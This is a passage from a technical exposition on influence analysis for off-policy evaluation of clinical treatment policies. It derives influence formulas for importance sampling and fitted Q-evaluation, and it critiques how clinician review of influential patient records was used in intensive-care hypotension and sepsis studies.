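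The last column uses the plain estimate, which was 1.3. That estimate is an ordinary average over $N$ patients, so removing one of them has this effect:

$$I_j=\frac{\hat v-w_jg_j}{N-1}$$

Some patients influence the two estimates differently. A, C and D have equal influence on the plain estimate because their returns are zero and contribute nothing, whatever their weights. Removing B raises the plain estimate, because B's contribution of 0.5 is below the average of 1.3, but lowers the weighted estimate, because B survived in a group with an estimated survival of 65%.

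The weighted estimate can also be written as a mixture of the patient's own return and the estimate from everyone else. This leads to a second form of the same influence:

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{W}\,\big(\hat v_{-j}-g_j\big)$$

One patient can therefore move a weighted estimate by at most that patient's share of the total weight multiplied by the range of possible returns. In the sepsis study by Pei and colleagues, one patient has two-thirds of the total weight, so the first factor in the original formula, $w_j/(W-w_j)$, is about 2. Removing this patient would move the estimate by about twice the gap between the estimate and the patient's return. Returns in that study run from −1 to 1, so the estimate could move by as much as two-thirds of 2, or 1.33.

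These figures don't apply directly to the study's reported gain, because its doubly robust estimator rescales the weights separately at each step, so a patient's influence is a sum over the steps of the stay. Pei and colleagues trained the fitted models on other patients, so removing a test patient doesn't change the predictions. For the same reason, reviewing the 500 test patients would not reveal a training patient on whom the predictions depended heavily.

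#### Two settings that affect the result

A record's share of the estimate depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the analyst scores death as −1 and survival as 0, instead of 0 and 1. The weighted estimate becomes −0.35. The patients, the policy and every record's influence stay the same, but E's share rises from 81% to 150%, and B's rises from 2.8% to 5.3%, enough to cross a 5% threshold. For a comparison of two policies, measuring influence against the estimated difference between them would make more sense, because developers usually make claims about that difference.

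The formulas also keep every other patient's weight fixed. This is correct if the analysts estimated clinicians' treatment probabilities from separate patients, as Pei and colleagues did. If they used the same patients, removing one changes the weights of others. In the earlier hospital example, one of 20 critically ill patients went untreated and had a weight of 20, while the other 19 had a weight of zero. The formula gives each of those 19 an influence of zero. But if the analysts remove one and estimate the probabilities again, the chance of going untreated becomes 1 in 19. The untreated patient's weight drops to 19, and the estimated survival rises from 76% to 76.8%.

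In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) measure how an estimate responds to small changes in a record. For importance sampling, they include how each change affects the estimate through the estimated model of clinicians' behaviour.

### Influence in fitted Q-evaluation

A transition's influence in fitted Q-evaluation is harder to trace because it can affect the value of states that come long before it. In the version that Gottesman and colleagues mostly use, each value is an average over neighbours, which are recorded transitions with the same treatment and a similar starting state. The low-blood-pressure study measures similarity by a weighted distance over the 29 state variables. Blood pressure, urine output and level of consciousness each have a weight of 15, and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) has a weight of 3.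 Two states count as similar if the distance between them is below 7.

Two matrices record who is whose neighbour. Each has one row and one column for every transition:

- $M_{ij}=1/N_i$ if transition $j$ is one of the $N_i$ neighbours of transition $i$'s starting state and treatment, and 0 otherwise.
- $M'_{ij}=1/N'_i$ if transition $j$ is one of the $N'_i$ neighbours of transition $i$'s next state, paired with the treatment the evaluation policy would choose there, and 0 otherwise.

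Multiplying by $M$ averages a quantity over the neighbours of each starting state. Multiplying by $M'$ does the same one step later. If $\mathbf r$ lists the rewards, $\hat{\mathbf q}$ the values at the starting states and $\hat{\mathbf q}'$ the values at the next states, then fitted Q-evaluation amounts to

$$\hat{\mathbf q}'=M'(\mathbf r+\gamma\hat{\mathbf q}')\qquad\qquad\hat{\mathbf q}=M(\mathbf r+\gamma\hat{\mathbf q}')$$

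Substituting the first equation into itself again and again removes $\hat{\mathbf q}'$ from the right-hand side:

$$\hat{\mathbf q}=\Phi\,\mathbf r\qquad\text{with}\qquad\Phi=M\big(I+\gamma M'+\gamma^2M'^2+\dots\big)$$

Each additional power of $M'$ reaches one step further into the future. The entry $\Phi_{ik}$ is how much the value at transition $i$ would rise if the reward at transition $k$ were one unit higher, so $\Phi$ can be called a propagation matrix.

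#### A two-step example

Suppose the records hold four transitions, the evaluation policy agrees with the treatment in all of them, and there is no discounting.

| Transition | Starting state | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low pressure | 0 | Improved |
| 2 | Low pressure | 0 | Improved |
| 3 | Improved | 0 | End of stay |
| 4 | Improved | 1 | End of stay |

Transitions 1 and 2 are neighbours, and so are 3 and 4. The next state of both 1 and 2 has 3 and 4 as its neighbours. The matrices are

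$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0&0\\0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\qquad M'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The improved state is worth 0.5, the average of its two outcomes, 0 and 1. The low-pressure state has no immediate reward and always leads to the improved state, so it is also worth 0.5. If the analyst removes transition 4, the only remaining outcome in the improved state is 0, and both states' values drop to 0. The influence of transition 4 on the starting value is therefore −0.5, even though transition 4 begins in a different state.

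#### The two routes

Removing transition $j$ can change the value at transition $i$ directly or through earlier steps. Let $y_j=r_j+\gamma\hat q'_j$ be the amount that transition $j$ contributes to any average that includes it.

Record $j$ directly affects the value at $i$ only if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$. The value $\hat q_i$ is then an average of $N_i$ numbers, including $y_j$, and removing $y_j$ from the average changes it by $(\hat q_i-y_j)/(N_i-1)$.

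The other route runs through every transition $k$ whose next state has $j$ as a neighbour. Removing $j$ changes the estimated value of that next state in the same way. For transition $k$, a change in the value of what comes next has the same effect as a change in its reward, after discounting, and $\Phi_{ik}$ gives the effect of such a change on $i$. Adding the two routes gives

$$I_{i,j}=\frac{\hat q_i-y_j}{N_i-1}\;+\;\sum_k\gamma\,\Phi_{ik}\,\frac{\hat q'_k-y_j}{N'_k-1}$$

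where the first term applies only if $j$ is a neighbour of $i$, and the sum covers only the transitions $k$ just described.

In the two-step example, the first term is absent when $i$ is transition 1 and $j$ is transition 4. The sum covers $k=1$ and $k=2$. For each, $\hat q'_k$ is 0.5, $y_4$ is 1 and there are two neighbours, so the fraction is −0.5. Both $\Phi_{11}$ and $\Phi_{12}$ are ½, so the sum is ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.5, as before.

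Each record's influence shrinks quickly as the number of neighbours grows. If the improved state had ten recorded outcomes, five of 0 and five of 1, removing one of the 1s would lower the starting value by only 0.056.

#### When the removed record was the only neighbour

The fraction's denominator is zero if $j$ was the only neighbour of $k$'s next state. Gottesman and colleagues then set the value of that next state to zero, because no records remain from which to estimate it. Influence is defined as the new value minus the old one, so the term in the sum must be $-\gamma\,\Phi_{ik}\,\hat q'_k$. Their printed formula has a positive sign here. For example, if transition 4 were the only record in the improved state, the starting value would be 1 with it and 0 without it, so its influence would be −1, but the printed sign gives +1.

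The calculation gives a next state with no neighbours a value of zero. In the low-blood-pressure study, the reward is −1 when the next pressure is 40 and rises to 0 at a pressure of 65 or more, so zero is also the value of a stay in which every later pressure is on target. Removing the only record of a bad course would therefore make the policy look better, because the calculation would replace the low value of that course with zero.

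### How exact the formula is

Gottesman and colleagues say they compute the influence exactly, whereas earlier work approximates it for neural networks. For the neighbour-based formula, the computation is exact only under a condition that real patients may not meet.

The formula uses the $\Phi$ computed from the full set of records, including the one the analyst wants to remove. This causes no error in the two-step example, because patients move from low pressure to the improved state and never back. The formula fails when a chain of neighbours can return to the removed record. A chain starts at one transition, moves to its next state, continues with any neighbour recorded there, and repeats these steps. It can pass from one patient's record to another's, so it can be longer than any single stay. If it reaches the removed record's neighbourhood twice, removing the record changes $\Phi$.

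The smallest case has one state and two transitions with the same treatment. Transition A ends the stay with a reward of 1. Transition B has a reward of 0 and returns to the same state. The discount factor is 0.5. The value $q$ of the state is the average of what the two transitions contribute:

$$q=\tfrac12\,(1)+\tfrac12\,(0+0.5\,q)\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac23$$

Without A, every recorded step returns to the state with no reward, so the value is 0 and the true influence of A is −0.667. The formula gives −0.444, which is a third too small in magnitude. Its direct term is (0.667 − 1)/(2 − 1) = −0.333. Its other term runs through B, for which $\Phi$ is 0.667, and is 0.5 × 0.667 × (−0.333) = −0.111. The formula accounts for the lower value of B's next state but not for B becoming the only neighbour there, which makes each return to the state certain to lead to another.

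The error is much smaller when there are more records. With ten transitions, five like A and five like B, the value of the state is again 0.667. Removing one of the A transitions changes it by −0.0513, and the formula gives −0.0494, about 4% too small. So the approximation is good in crowded parts of the data and worst for records with few neighbours, which are the ones that influence analysis is most likely to flag.

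The formula does even worse on the two-transition example without discounting. A patient who keeps returning to the state will eventually leave it with a reward of 1, so the state is worth 1. A's contribution equals that value, so the formula gives A an influence of zero. But removing A lowers the state's value from 1 to 0, because no remaining record leads out of the state. This case is relevant to the low-blood-pressure study, which used no discounting, although that study's neighbourhoods usually contain more than two transitions.

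Whether chains return in practice depends on the state. In the low-blood-pressure study, the state includes the total amounts of fluid and vasopressor given so far. These totals never fall, so it is harder for a treated patient to return to an earlier state. But a stable patient who goes untreated at two decisions in a row may have almost the same state both times, so the two transitions can be neighbours. Records changed even less in the stroke registry that Rhee analysed, where 98.3% of the state features were almost constant from one time step to the next, with correlations above 0.99. A neighbour-based estimate from such records would contain many returning chains.

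Computing $\Phi$ without the removed record makes the formula exact. Doing this for every record takes more computation, so analysts might use the quick formula to make a shortlist, then repeat the evaluation with each shortlisted record deleted in turn. That would correct the figures for those records, but it would miss a record like A in the undiscounted case, because its calculated influence is zero.

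A smaller discrepancy arises if the removed record is a patient's first transition. Removing it should also remove one starting point from the average, but the formula still includes that point. With a few hundred starting points, this makes little difference.

### The linear version

Gottesman and colleagues also derive the influence for a linear form of fitted Q-evaluation. Here the value of a state and treatment is a weighted sum of features, $\hat q(s,a)=\psi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\psi$ lists the features and $\theta$ the coefficients. Let $\psi_n$ be the features of transition $n$, and $\psi'_n$ the features of its next state paired with the evaluation policy's treatment. The coefficients solve one system of equations:

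$$\theta=C^{-1}b\qquad\quad C=\sum_n\psi_n\big(\psi_n-\gamma\psi'_n\big)^\top\qquad\quad b=\sum_n r_n\psi_n$$

The expensive parts are building $C$ and inverting it. When the analyst removes transition $j$, $b$ loses the term $r_j\psi_j$, and $C$ becomes

$$C_{-j}=C-\psi_j\psi_j^\top+\gamma\,\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$$

Each of the two added terms is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one. If the inverse of a matrix $A$ is already known, a standard identity gives the new inverse after a change of this kind:

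$$\big(A+uv^\top\big)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}uv^\top A^{-1}}{1+v^\top A^{-1}u}$$

The analyst applies the identity twice, first to remove $\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ and then to add $\gamma\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$. Multiplying the resulting inverse by the reduced $b$ gives the coefficients that exclude transition $j$, without refitting the regression. The published equations apply the discount factor twice, once in the definition of the next-state features and again in the update, so anyone implementing them should check it.

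Because both terms begin with the same column $\psi_j$, the two updates can be combined into one, which leads to a simpler expression:

$$\theta_{-j}-\theta=-\,\frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\,e_j}{1-h_j}$$

Here $e_j=r_j+\gamma\psi_j'^\top\theta-\psi_j^\top\theta$ is the error in the model's prediction for transition $j$, and $h_j=(\psi_j-\gamma\psi'_j)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j$ measures how much the fit depends on that transition. The influence is large when the model predicts the transition badly and few other transitions resemble it, and zero when the prediction is perfect. The weighted importance sampling formula has the same structure, with the patient's weight in place of $h_j$ and the gap between return and estimate in place of $e_j$.

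The linear formula gives the correct answer in the example with a returning chain. With a single feature equal to 1, $C$ is 1.5 and $\theta$ is 0.667. For transition A, the error is 0.333 and $h$ is 0.667, so the change is −(0.333 / 1.5) / 0.333 = −0.667. The result is exact because the inverse after the update already includes every return to the state. A similar correction could fix the neighbour-based formula, since removing a record changes only the rows of $M'$ where it was a neighbour.

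In the neighbour version, removing a record first changes the values of nearby states, then the values of states that lead to them. In the linear version, it changes the coefficients, and through them the values of all patients at once, including patients who have little in common with the removed one.

The linear formula describes the solution of the system of equations, but fitted Q-evaluation uses repeated regression to approximate that solution and may never reach it. In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) show that repeated linear regression and the direct solution address the same equations, and derive the exact conditions under which the regression converges. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) also stresses that a linear form alone does not guarantee that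 the rounds of regression are stable, and proposes reweighting the regression to stabilize them.

Repeated regression can diverge even with a single transition. Consider a transition from a state with a feature value of 1 to one with a feature value of 2, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Each round of regression multiplies the last coefficient by 1.8 and adds 1, giving 1, 2.8, 6.04 and so on without limit. The equations still have a solution, −1.25, which is negative although the only reward is positive. An influence formula based on that solution would be exact for a value that repeated regression never produces. Analysts should therefore check that the regression converges before using the formula.

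### What the calculation costs

The obvious alternative to these formulas is to delete each record in turn and repeat the whole evaluation, which would take 6,863 repetitions for the low-blood-pressure data. Measuring how each record affects the training of a policy takes even more computation. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) gives a range of a thousand to a million training rounds for one agent. Retraining for every record squares that number, to between a million and a trillion rounds.

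The formulas reduce the computation as follows, where $N$ is the number of records, $T$ the number of rounds of fitted Q-evaluation, $S$ the number of starting points and $D$ the number of features.

| Estimator | Work for the estimate | Work for all influences |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, given the weights | $N$ | $N$ |
| Fitted Q-evaluation with neighbours | $N^2T$ | $N\times S$ |
| Linear fitted Q-evaluation | $ND^2$ | $ND^3$ |

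These expressions show how the work grows but leave out constant factors. For importance sampling, the analyst stores the total weight and the estimate, and each patient's influence then takes one short calculation. For the neighbour-based version, the low-blood-pressure data have at most 346 starting points, and the longest stay has 49 transitions. By these expressions, the influence analysis needs roughly a thousandth of the work of the estimate, because the matrix $\Phi$, which takes a lot of computation, is already available.

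The linear version is less favourable because, with 29 state variables and separate coefficients for each of 16 treatments, it would have 464 features, and the influence analysis would take hundreds of times as much computation as the original fit. The combined update avoids this because it never multiplies two full matrices. It needs about $D^2$ operations per record, so the analysis's computation grows at the same rate as the fit's.

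Gottesman and colleagues reach the low figure for the neighbour-based version partly by skipping some records. The influence formula sums over every transition whose next state has the removed record as a neighbour. They argue that a record's influence falls as the number of these transitions rises, so an analyst can skip any record with more than a cut-off number of them without missing one whose influence is above the threshold.

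The argument fails when many patients reach a state but few of them receive the policy's treatment there. Suppose 100 patients in the two-step example reach the improved state, but only two then receive the treatment that the policy would choose, with outcomes of 0 and 1. Removing the second outcome still takes the starting value from 0.5 to 0. But the analyst would skip this record because it is a neighbour to the next step of 100 transitions, above the cut-off of 40 for a 5% threshold in this case. Analysts most need influence analysis to detect shortages of overlap like this. The shortcut is unnecessary for total influence, because if the analyst first averages $\Phi$ over the starting points, the sums for all records together take at most about $N^2$ operations, which is still fewer than the estimate itself takes.

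None of these formulas covers neural networks, which many recent evaluations use, so researchers have to approximate a record's influence in those cases. *RL-IF* (2026) derives such an approximation for agents that collect their own data during training, where removing a record changes both the later updates and the data the agent collects afterward. Off-policy evaluation avoids the second complication because removing one patient record doesn't change the others.

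### Which records become influential

Gottesman and colleagues illustrate the neighbour-based formula with a simple navigation task. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and takes noisy steps of length 1 in a diagonal direction. The reward is highest along the path the agent usually follows and decreases on either side. All the steps use the same action, so the distance between two transitions is the distance between two points on the plane.

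The researchers compared three regions, leaving one full of transitions and deleting most of the transitions from the other two. The agent went on to places with high rewards from one of the thinned regions but not from the other. The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times with new data and recorded the influence of the transitions in each region.

| Region | Transitions nearby | Leads to reward | Influence |
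|---|---|---|---|
| I | Many | Yes | Low |
| II | Few | Yes | High |
| III | Few | No | Extremely low |

The influence formula explains this pattern. In region II, each average covers few neighbours, so the denominators are small and one noisy step can change the value a lot. That change carries back to the starting point because the agent passes through this region on its way to the rewards. The records in region III have equally few neighbours, but what follows them is worth almost nothing whichever record the analyst removes.

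A record's influence depends on how much it differs from the average of its neighbours, not simply on how large its reward is. If two records in a sparse region have the same outcome, removing either one alone does not change the estimate, even when both lead to a large reward. Removing both can change it. In a medical study where rewards are penalties, the influential records may be the ones that lead to very low blood pressure. The demonstration shows how influence behaves when the researchers control where the data are sparse, but it did not test whether influential records tend to be wrong.

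Influence depends on the estimator as well as the records. Gottesman and colleagues applied plain, weighted and per-decision importance sampling to the same simulated cancer patients. The per-decision form weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point. The distribution of influence and the five most influential patients differed between the three estimators. Lobo and colleagues found a similar dependence when they deliberately altered records instead of removing them. Across five datasets, weighted importance sampling was generally among the less sensitive estimators, while the per-decision and weighted doubly robust estimators were among the most sensitive.

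A record's influence also depends on the evaluation policy. A patient who received an early vasopressor may have a large weight under a policy that favours early vasopressors and zero weight under one that never uses them. A record is therefore influential only for a particular policy, and a list of influential records may not hold after the policy changes.

Analysts' settings can change the list even when the policy and estimator are fixed. If analysts widen the distance within which states count as neighbours, each average includes more records and each record has less influence. If the distance is wide enough, a patient with a pressure of 45 becomes a neighbour of one with a pressure of 75, provided both received the same treatment. The estimate then treats two very different patients as interchangeable, even though no single record affects it much. Low influence is reassuring only if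 the neighbours are alike, which a clinician can judge by looking at pairs of patients the method treats as neighbours.

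## What a clinician decides about an influential record

Once analysts know each record's influence, they have to decide what it implies for the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues describe a process for doing this, and only part of it needs a clinician.

The analysts first compare every record's influence with the threshold. If none exceeds it, the estimate appears stable, although Gottesman and colleagues caution that it could still be wrong in ways the method does not detect. If some records exceed it, the analysts check them for dead ends, which are transitions to a state where no similar patient in the data received the policy's treatment. If an influential record is a dead end, the data are insufficient to evaluate the policy, whatever a clinician might think of the patient. The analysts show the other influential records to a clinician, who judges whether each one is representative.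 If all of them are, the analysts can keep some confidence in the estimate. If one is not, they can reject the estimate, remove the record and repeat the calculation, or restrict the claim to patients whose values do not depend on that record.

Analysts can look for dead ends only with a method that uses neighbours. Those who use linear regression, neural networks or importance sampling can still rank records by influence, but they need another way to find where data are missing.

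Gottesman and colleagues do not justify their 5% threshold, and the right level depends on the claim. If a policy has an estimated value of 0.51 and clinicians' practice has a value of 0.50, a record with an influence of 3% could reverse the comparison without reaching the threshold. For a policy that seemed to double the value of current practice, a 5% threshold would be stricter than necessary.

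### Which records count as representative

Gottesman and colleagues call a transition representative if the treatment, given in that state, is likely to lead to the next state in the record. Taken literally, "likely" is too strict. Suppose five similar patients received the same treatment, and four did well, with a return of 0, while one deteriorated, with a return of −1. The estimated value is −0.2. Removing the patient who deteriorated changes it to 0, a shift of 100%, while removing one of the others changes it to −0.25, a shift of 25%. The record of the patient who deteriorated is therefore the most influential, but it shows an unlikely outcome, seen in only one of the five patients. A clinician who rejected it for that reason would make the treatment look free of risk. A better question is whether similar patients could plausibly follow this course under this treatment, even if most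 would not.

A plausible record can still leave the estimate very imprecise. In the earlier five-patient example, a clinician might find patient E's survival believable, but might have found E's death just as believable, and that would have made the estimate 0.05 instead of 0.65. If a clinician approved the dominant patient's record in the sepsis evaluation by Pei and colleagues, some errors would be less likely, but the effective sample size would still be about two. Gottesman and colleagues agree that expert review complements statistical error bounds but does not replace them.

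Clinicians may also lack the information they need to judge a record. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reviewed the progress notes of 50 patients whose clinicians had departed from a learned policy (*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, 2022). The notes contained general plans, such as weaning the patient off a vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for the specific treatments. A reviewer may therefore have to guess why a patient went untreated.

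### One transition can stand for a sequence

Influential transitions often come in sequences. Gottesman and colleagues commonly found sequences in which removing any single transition had the same effect as removing all of them.

Suppose two patients start in the same state and receive the same treatment. One patient's stay ends with no reward. The other goes through three more transitions, unlike anything else in the data, and the last has a reward of 1. Without discounting, the starting state is worth 0.5. If the analysts remove any one of the three transitions, the data no longer show what follows the state where it began, so the calculation gives that state a value of zero, and the starting state's value also falls to 0. Each of the three transitions therefore has an influence of −0.5, and removing all three together also lowers the value by 0.5.

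The clinician needs to see the whole sequence, even if the question concerns a single step. If the analysts show only one of these three transitions, the review is shorter, but that transition may look normal while another contains the error.

### Dead ends below the threshold

The rule about dead ends applies only to influential transitions, so many dead ends can fall outside it. This matters most in studies like the low-blood-pressure one, where a missing future is scored as zero, the best possible score.

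Suppose 100 similar patients receive the same treatment. Seventy of them have a return of −1. The other 30 reach a state in which nobody received the policy's treatment, so the calculation scores them as 0. The estimate is −0.70. Removing one of the 30 changes it by 1%, and removing one of the 70 changes it by less than half a percent, so no single removal exceeds the threshold and the estimate appears stable. But if the 30 patients would have done as badly as the rest, the correct value is −1.

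Analysts can prevent this by counting all the dead ends, whatever their influence. They need to exclude transitions that actually end a stay, since those have no future rewards to estimate. Each remaining dead end also identifies a combination of patient type and treatment that is missing from the records.

### What to do about a bad record

Rejecting the estimate is the safest response, though it means giving up the claim it supports. It is the only honest response if the records lack the patients needed to evaluate the policy.

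Removing the record makes sense if it contains an error that nobody can correct. But the most influential records tend to have few neighbours, and removing one can create a new dead end. In the three-transition sequence above, removing the middle transition leaves the first with no transition to follow it. The analysts then have to conclude that they can't evaluate the policy, which is the same outcome as rejection.

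Analysts can also correct a record, which keeps the patient in the data but requires someone to know the right value. Gottesman and colleagues do not list correction as an option, although they used it in their intensive-care experiment.

To restrict the claim, analysts use individual influence, which measures how much each starting patient's value depends on the bad record. If 15 of 100 starting patients depend on it, the analysts can recalculate the average for the other 85 and make the claim only for patients like them. This helps only if clinicians can tell the two groups apart, for example because all 15 had kidney failure. Otherwise, nobody would know which future patients the claim covers. Restricting the claim is rarely possible with linear fitted Q-evaluation, because one bad record affects almost every patient's value.

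### Four simulated cancer cases

Gottesman and colleagues first demonstrated the procedure on a published simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate the correct value and compare it with the estimate. Four variables describe each simulated patient, and each step lasts a month. The evaluation policy gives chemotherapy for 15 months, then none through month 30. The simulated clinicians mostly follow this policy but choose at random 30% of the time. If a random choice is equally likely to be chemotherapy or nothing, fewer than 1% of patients follow the policy for all 30 months.

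| Case | What exceeded the 5% threshold | Error in the value estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many records, predictable responses | Nothing | Under 1% | The estimate appears reliable |
| Fewer records, predictable responses | A sequence ending in a dead end | 38% | The records cannot support an evaluation |
| Slightly random responses | Several transitions along the expected course | 8% | A clinician would accept the records |
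| More random responses | Transitions that start near the expected course and then leave it | 23% | A clinician would reject the estimate |

The procedure leads to a sensible conclusion in all four cases. However, Gottesman and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and do not report how often the procedure would be right over many simulated datasets. No clinician took part, so the verdicts in the last two rows are what the researchers expected a clinician to say. The researchers could also see the expected course under the policy drawn on the same graph, which clinicians looking at real patients would not have.

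The case with the 23% error also shows why deleting outliers can be a mistake. The simulator has no charting errors, so the extreme patients are real results of random variation in how tumours respond. They distort the estimate because the dataset contains too few patients to balance them. Rejecting the estimate is reasonable, but deleting these patients would make tumours look more predictable than they are.

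### Six transitions from intensive care

The second experiment used records from real patients with acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). Gottesman and colleagues started with about 60,000 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. They kept adults who spent at least 24 hours in a medical intensive care unit and had at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure at or below 65. They used only the first 48 hours of each stay, because the intensivist working with them advised that clinicians often treat low blood pressure very differently after that. This left 1,733 admissions. To save computation, they used 346 to learn a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it.

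The policy recommends whatever treatment clinicians chose most often in the 50 most similar states in the training data. Because it follows common practice, the records contain many examples of the treatments it recommends, which should make it one of the easiest policies to evaluate. Even so, six transitions, or about one in 1,100, exceeded the 5% threshold.

The researchers displayed each of these transitions on a chart that also covered the hours before and after it. The chart showed the patient's blood pressure, urine output, level of consciousness and treatments, with the treatments given both as actual doses and as the categories used in the calculation. Shading marked the abnormal range for each measurement. The chart did not include the neighbouring records that the calculation had averaged with the one displayed.

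One transition began with a sudden, large drop in blood pressure, after which the patient received no treatment. Removing this transition would have changed the estimate by 29%. The patient was awake and alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant drop. The researchers replaced the low reading with the patient's most recent normal value, 80, and repeated the evaluation. The transition's influence no longer exceeded the threshold.

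In another transition, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment did not begin until the next step. The intensivist attributed the delay to an error in the recorded time. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this transition also dropped below the threshold.

### How much the experiment can show

The two cases show that influence analysis can lead a clinician to a suspicious entry among thousands of transitions, but they are weaker evidence that the corrections were right.

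The intensivist said the low reading could be a monitor error or a real drop in pressure that lasted a few minutes and resolved without treatment. If the monitor was wrong, replacing the value is appropriate. If the drop was real, the original record was accurate, and changing the reading to 80 deletes evidence that some patients with low readings do well untreated. The published account does not report which explanation was correct, and the data may not be enough to determine it.

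The drop in influence after each correction does not show that the original record was wrong either. A patient with very low pressure and no treatment has few neighbours, because clinicians usually treat such patients. With a pressure of 80, the same patient probably joins many stable, untreated patients, and each member of such a large group has little influence. This change would have reduced the record's influence even if the original reading had been accurate. Moving the fluid treatments may have reduced influence in a similar way, by placing the deteriorating patient among others who received fluid promptly.

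The low reading may also point to a problem with how the researchers prepared the data. They inferred some decision points from low readings and described each state by the lowest pressure since the previous decision, so a single stray reading could both create a decision point and define the patient's state there. The lack of treatment would then count as a deliberate choice to leave a patient in danger untreated. After finding one such case, analysts could look for isolated low readings in all 346 stays, or require two low readings in a row before adding a decision point. Gottesman and colleagues report correcting only the one whose influence exceeded the threshold.

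They also give the intensivist's verdicts on only two of the six transitions. An appendix shows the other four without comment, and two of those come from the same patient's stay. Readers can't tell whether the intensivist found these four representative, found further errors or was unsure.

The same intensivist advised on preparing the data and helped set the weights that determine which patients count as similar. This is a reasonable use of clinical knowledge, but it means that one person's views shaped both which records were influential and the verdicts on them. A second clinician, working separately, could have shown whether the verdicts were repeatable.

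The experiment had no comparison group. If the intensivist had also reviewed six transitions chosen at random, without knowing which transitions were the influential ones, the researchers could have compared the number of problems in each set. If errors were just as common in the random set, high influence would not itself be a sign of error, but influence analysis would still be useful because it would identify the errors that affect the estimate most.

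Most importantly, Gottesman and colleagues do not report the policy's estimated value before or after the corrections, or the value of clinicians' actual practice. A reader therefore cannot tell whether correcting the transition that had a 29% influence made the policy look better or worse, or whether it would have changed anyone's decision about using it.

### A later review that started from surprising recommendations

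No later study appears to have asked clinicians to review records chosen for their influence on a value estimate. The closest is *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), in which Ji, Oberst and colleagues, including a physician, rebuilt the AI Clinician from the records of 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They then looked for patients for whom the policy recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome, and compared the model's simulated courses with the full medical notes.

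The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor for a patient who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in that state 30 millilitres and no vasopressor. The notes recorded signs of fluid in this patient's lungs, which more fluid could have made worse. Another patient, who had advanced lung cancer, died after deciding with family and physicians to stop aggressive treatment, but all five simulated courses for this patient ended in survival.

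Ji and colleagues used these records, without editing them, to form suspicions about the model, then tested those suspicions on the whole dataset. In the surgical patient's state, clinicians had chosen the aggressive treatment for only six patients in the training data, all of whom survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. The model had therefore learned to prefer the aggressive treatment based on six patients, and a single death among them would have lowered their survival rate to 83%.

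Influence analysis could have missed this problem, because removing any one of the six survivors would leave the treatment's survival rate at 100%.

The simulated courses also often ended with the patient leaving intensive care while still on a vasopressor, which made no clinical sense. This happened in 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the training data. Ji and colleagues linked it partly to the original study having cut long stays short and treated the cut as a discharge, a problem that correcting individual patients' records would not have fixed.

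### How accurate corrections can bias an estimate

In official statistics, editing means checking data for errors and correcting them. Many statistical agencies use or have considered selective editing, in which staff check only the suspicious answers that would affect the published figure most. In *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing*, Ilves and Laitila (2009) explain that this saves much work. In an earlier study of Canadian retail data, for example, recontacting only a third of the businesses with suspicious answers barely reduced accuracy. But the errors in the unchecked answers remain, and the agency does not know how much bias they cause.

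Reviewing influential patient records can bias an estimate even if the clinician never makes a mistake. Suppose 100 similar transitions include ten with a return of −1 and 90 with a return of 0, so the correct value is −0.10. Errors in the data make two of the bad outcomes look good and two of the good ones look bad. The errors cancel, so the estimate is still −0.10.

Removing one of the ten records with a return of −1 changes the estimate by 9%, so all ten exceed a 5% threshold. Removing one of the other 90 changes it by only 1%. A clinician reviews the ten influential records and finds two whose return of −1 is wrong. After the analysts fix them, eight records have a return of −1 and the estimate becomes −0.08. Both corrections are accurate, but the policy now looks 20% better than it should because nobody looked for bad outcomes recorded as good.

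Mistakes and preferences can add to this bias. In the five-patient example, patients D and E were the most influential. If the clinician accepts both, the estimated survival is 65%. Rejecting only D, who died, raises it to 81%, and rejecting only E, who survived, lowers it to 12.5%. Rejecting both gives 25%. The clinician's two decisions therefore determine whether the policy's estimated survival is well above or well below the 40% under current practice. A reviewer who wants the policy to succeed may look harder for reasons to reject D.

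Researchers can also mistakenly judge a review by whether it improves the result. Zhang and colleagues changed their low-blood-pressure model several times in response to clinicians' comments, adding variables and limiting the analysis to patients with lower pressure. The estimated advantage over current practice rose from 0.15 in an earlier version to 0.37 in the final one, which they call a positive sign that the process improved the policies. It may have, but changing the variables and the patients also changes the evaluation, so a larger advantage doesn't prove that the advice was good. They also say that promising estimates do not guarantee that a policy is effective or even safe.

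Survey agencies can often ask a respondent again if an answer looks wrong, and the method of Ilves and Laitila assumes that checking produces the correct value. Hospitals can't retake an old blood pressure reading, so a clinician's correction remains a judgement. Mistaken judgements can make estimates worse. *CANDOR* (2024) found this for a different kind of expert input, forecasts of how patients would have done under other treatments. When the forecasts were imperfect, two of its three estimators did worse than they would have without them.

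### Safeguards for the review

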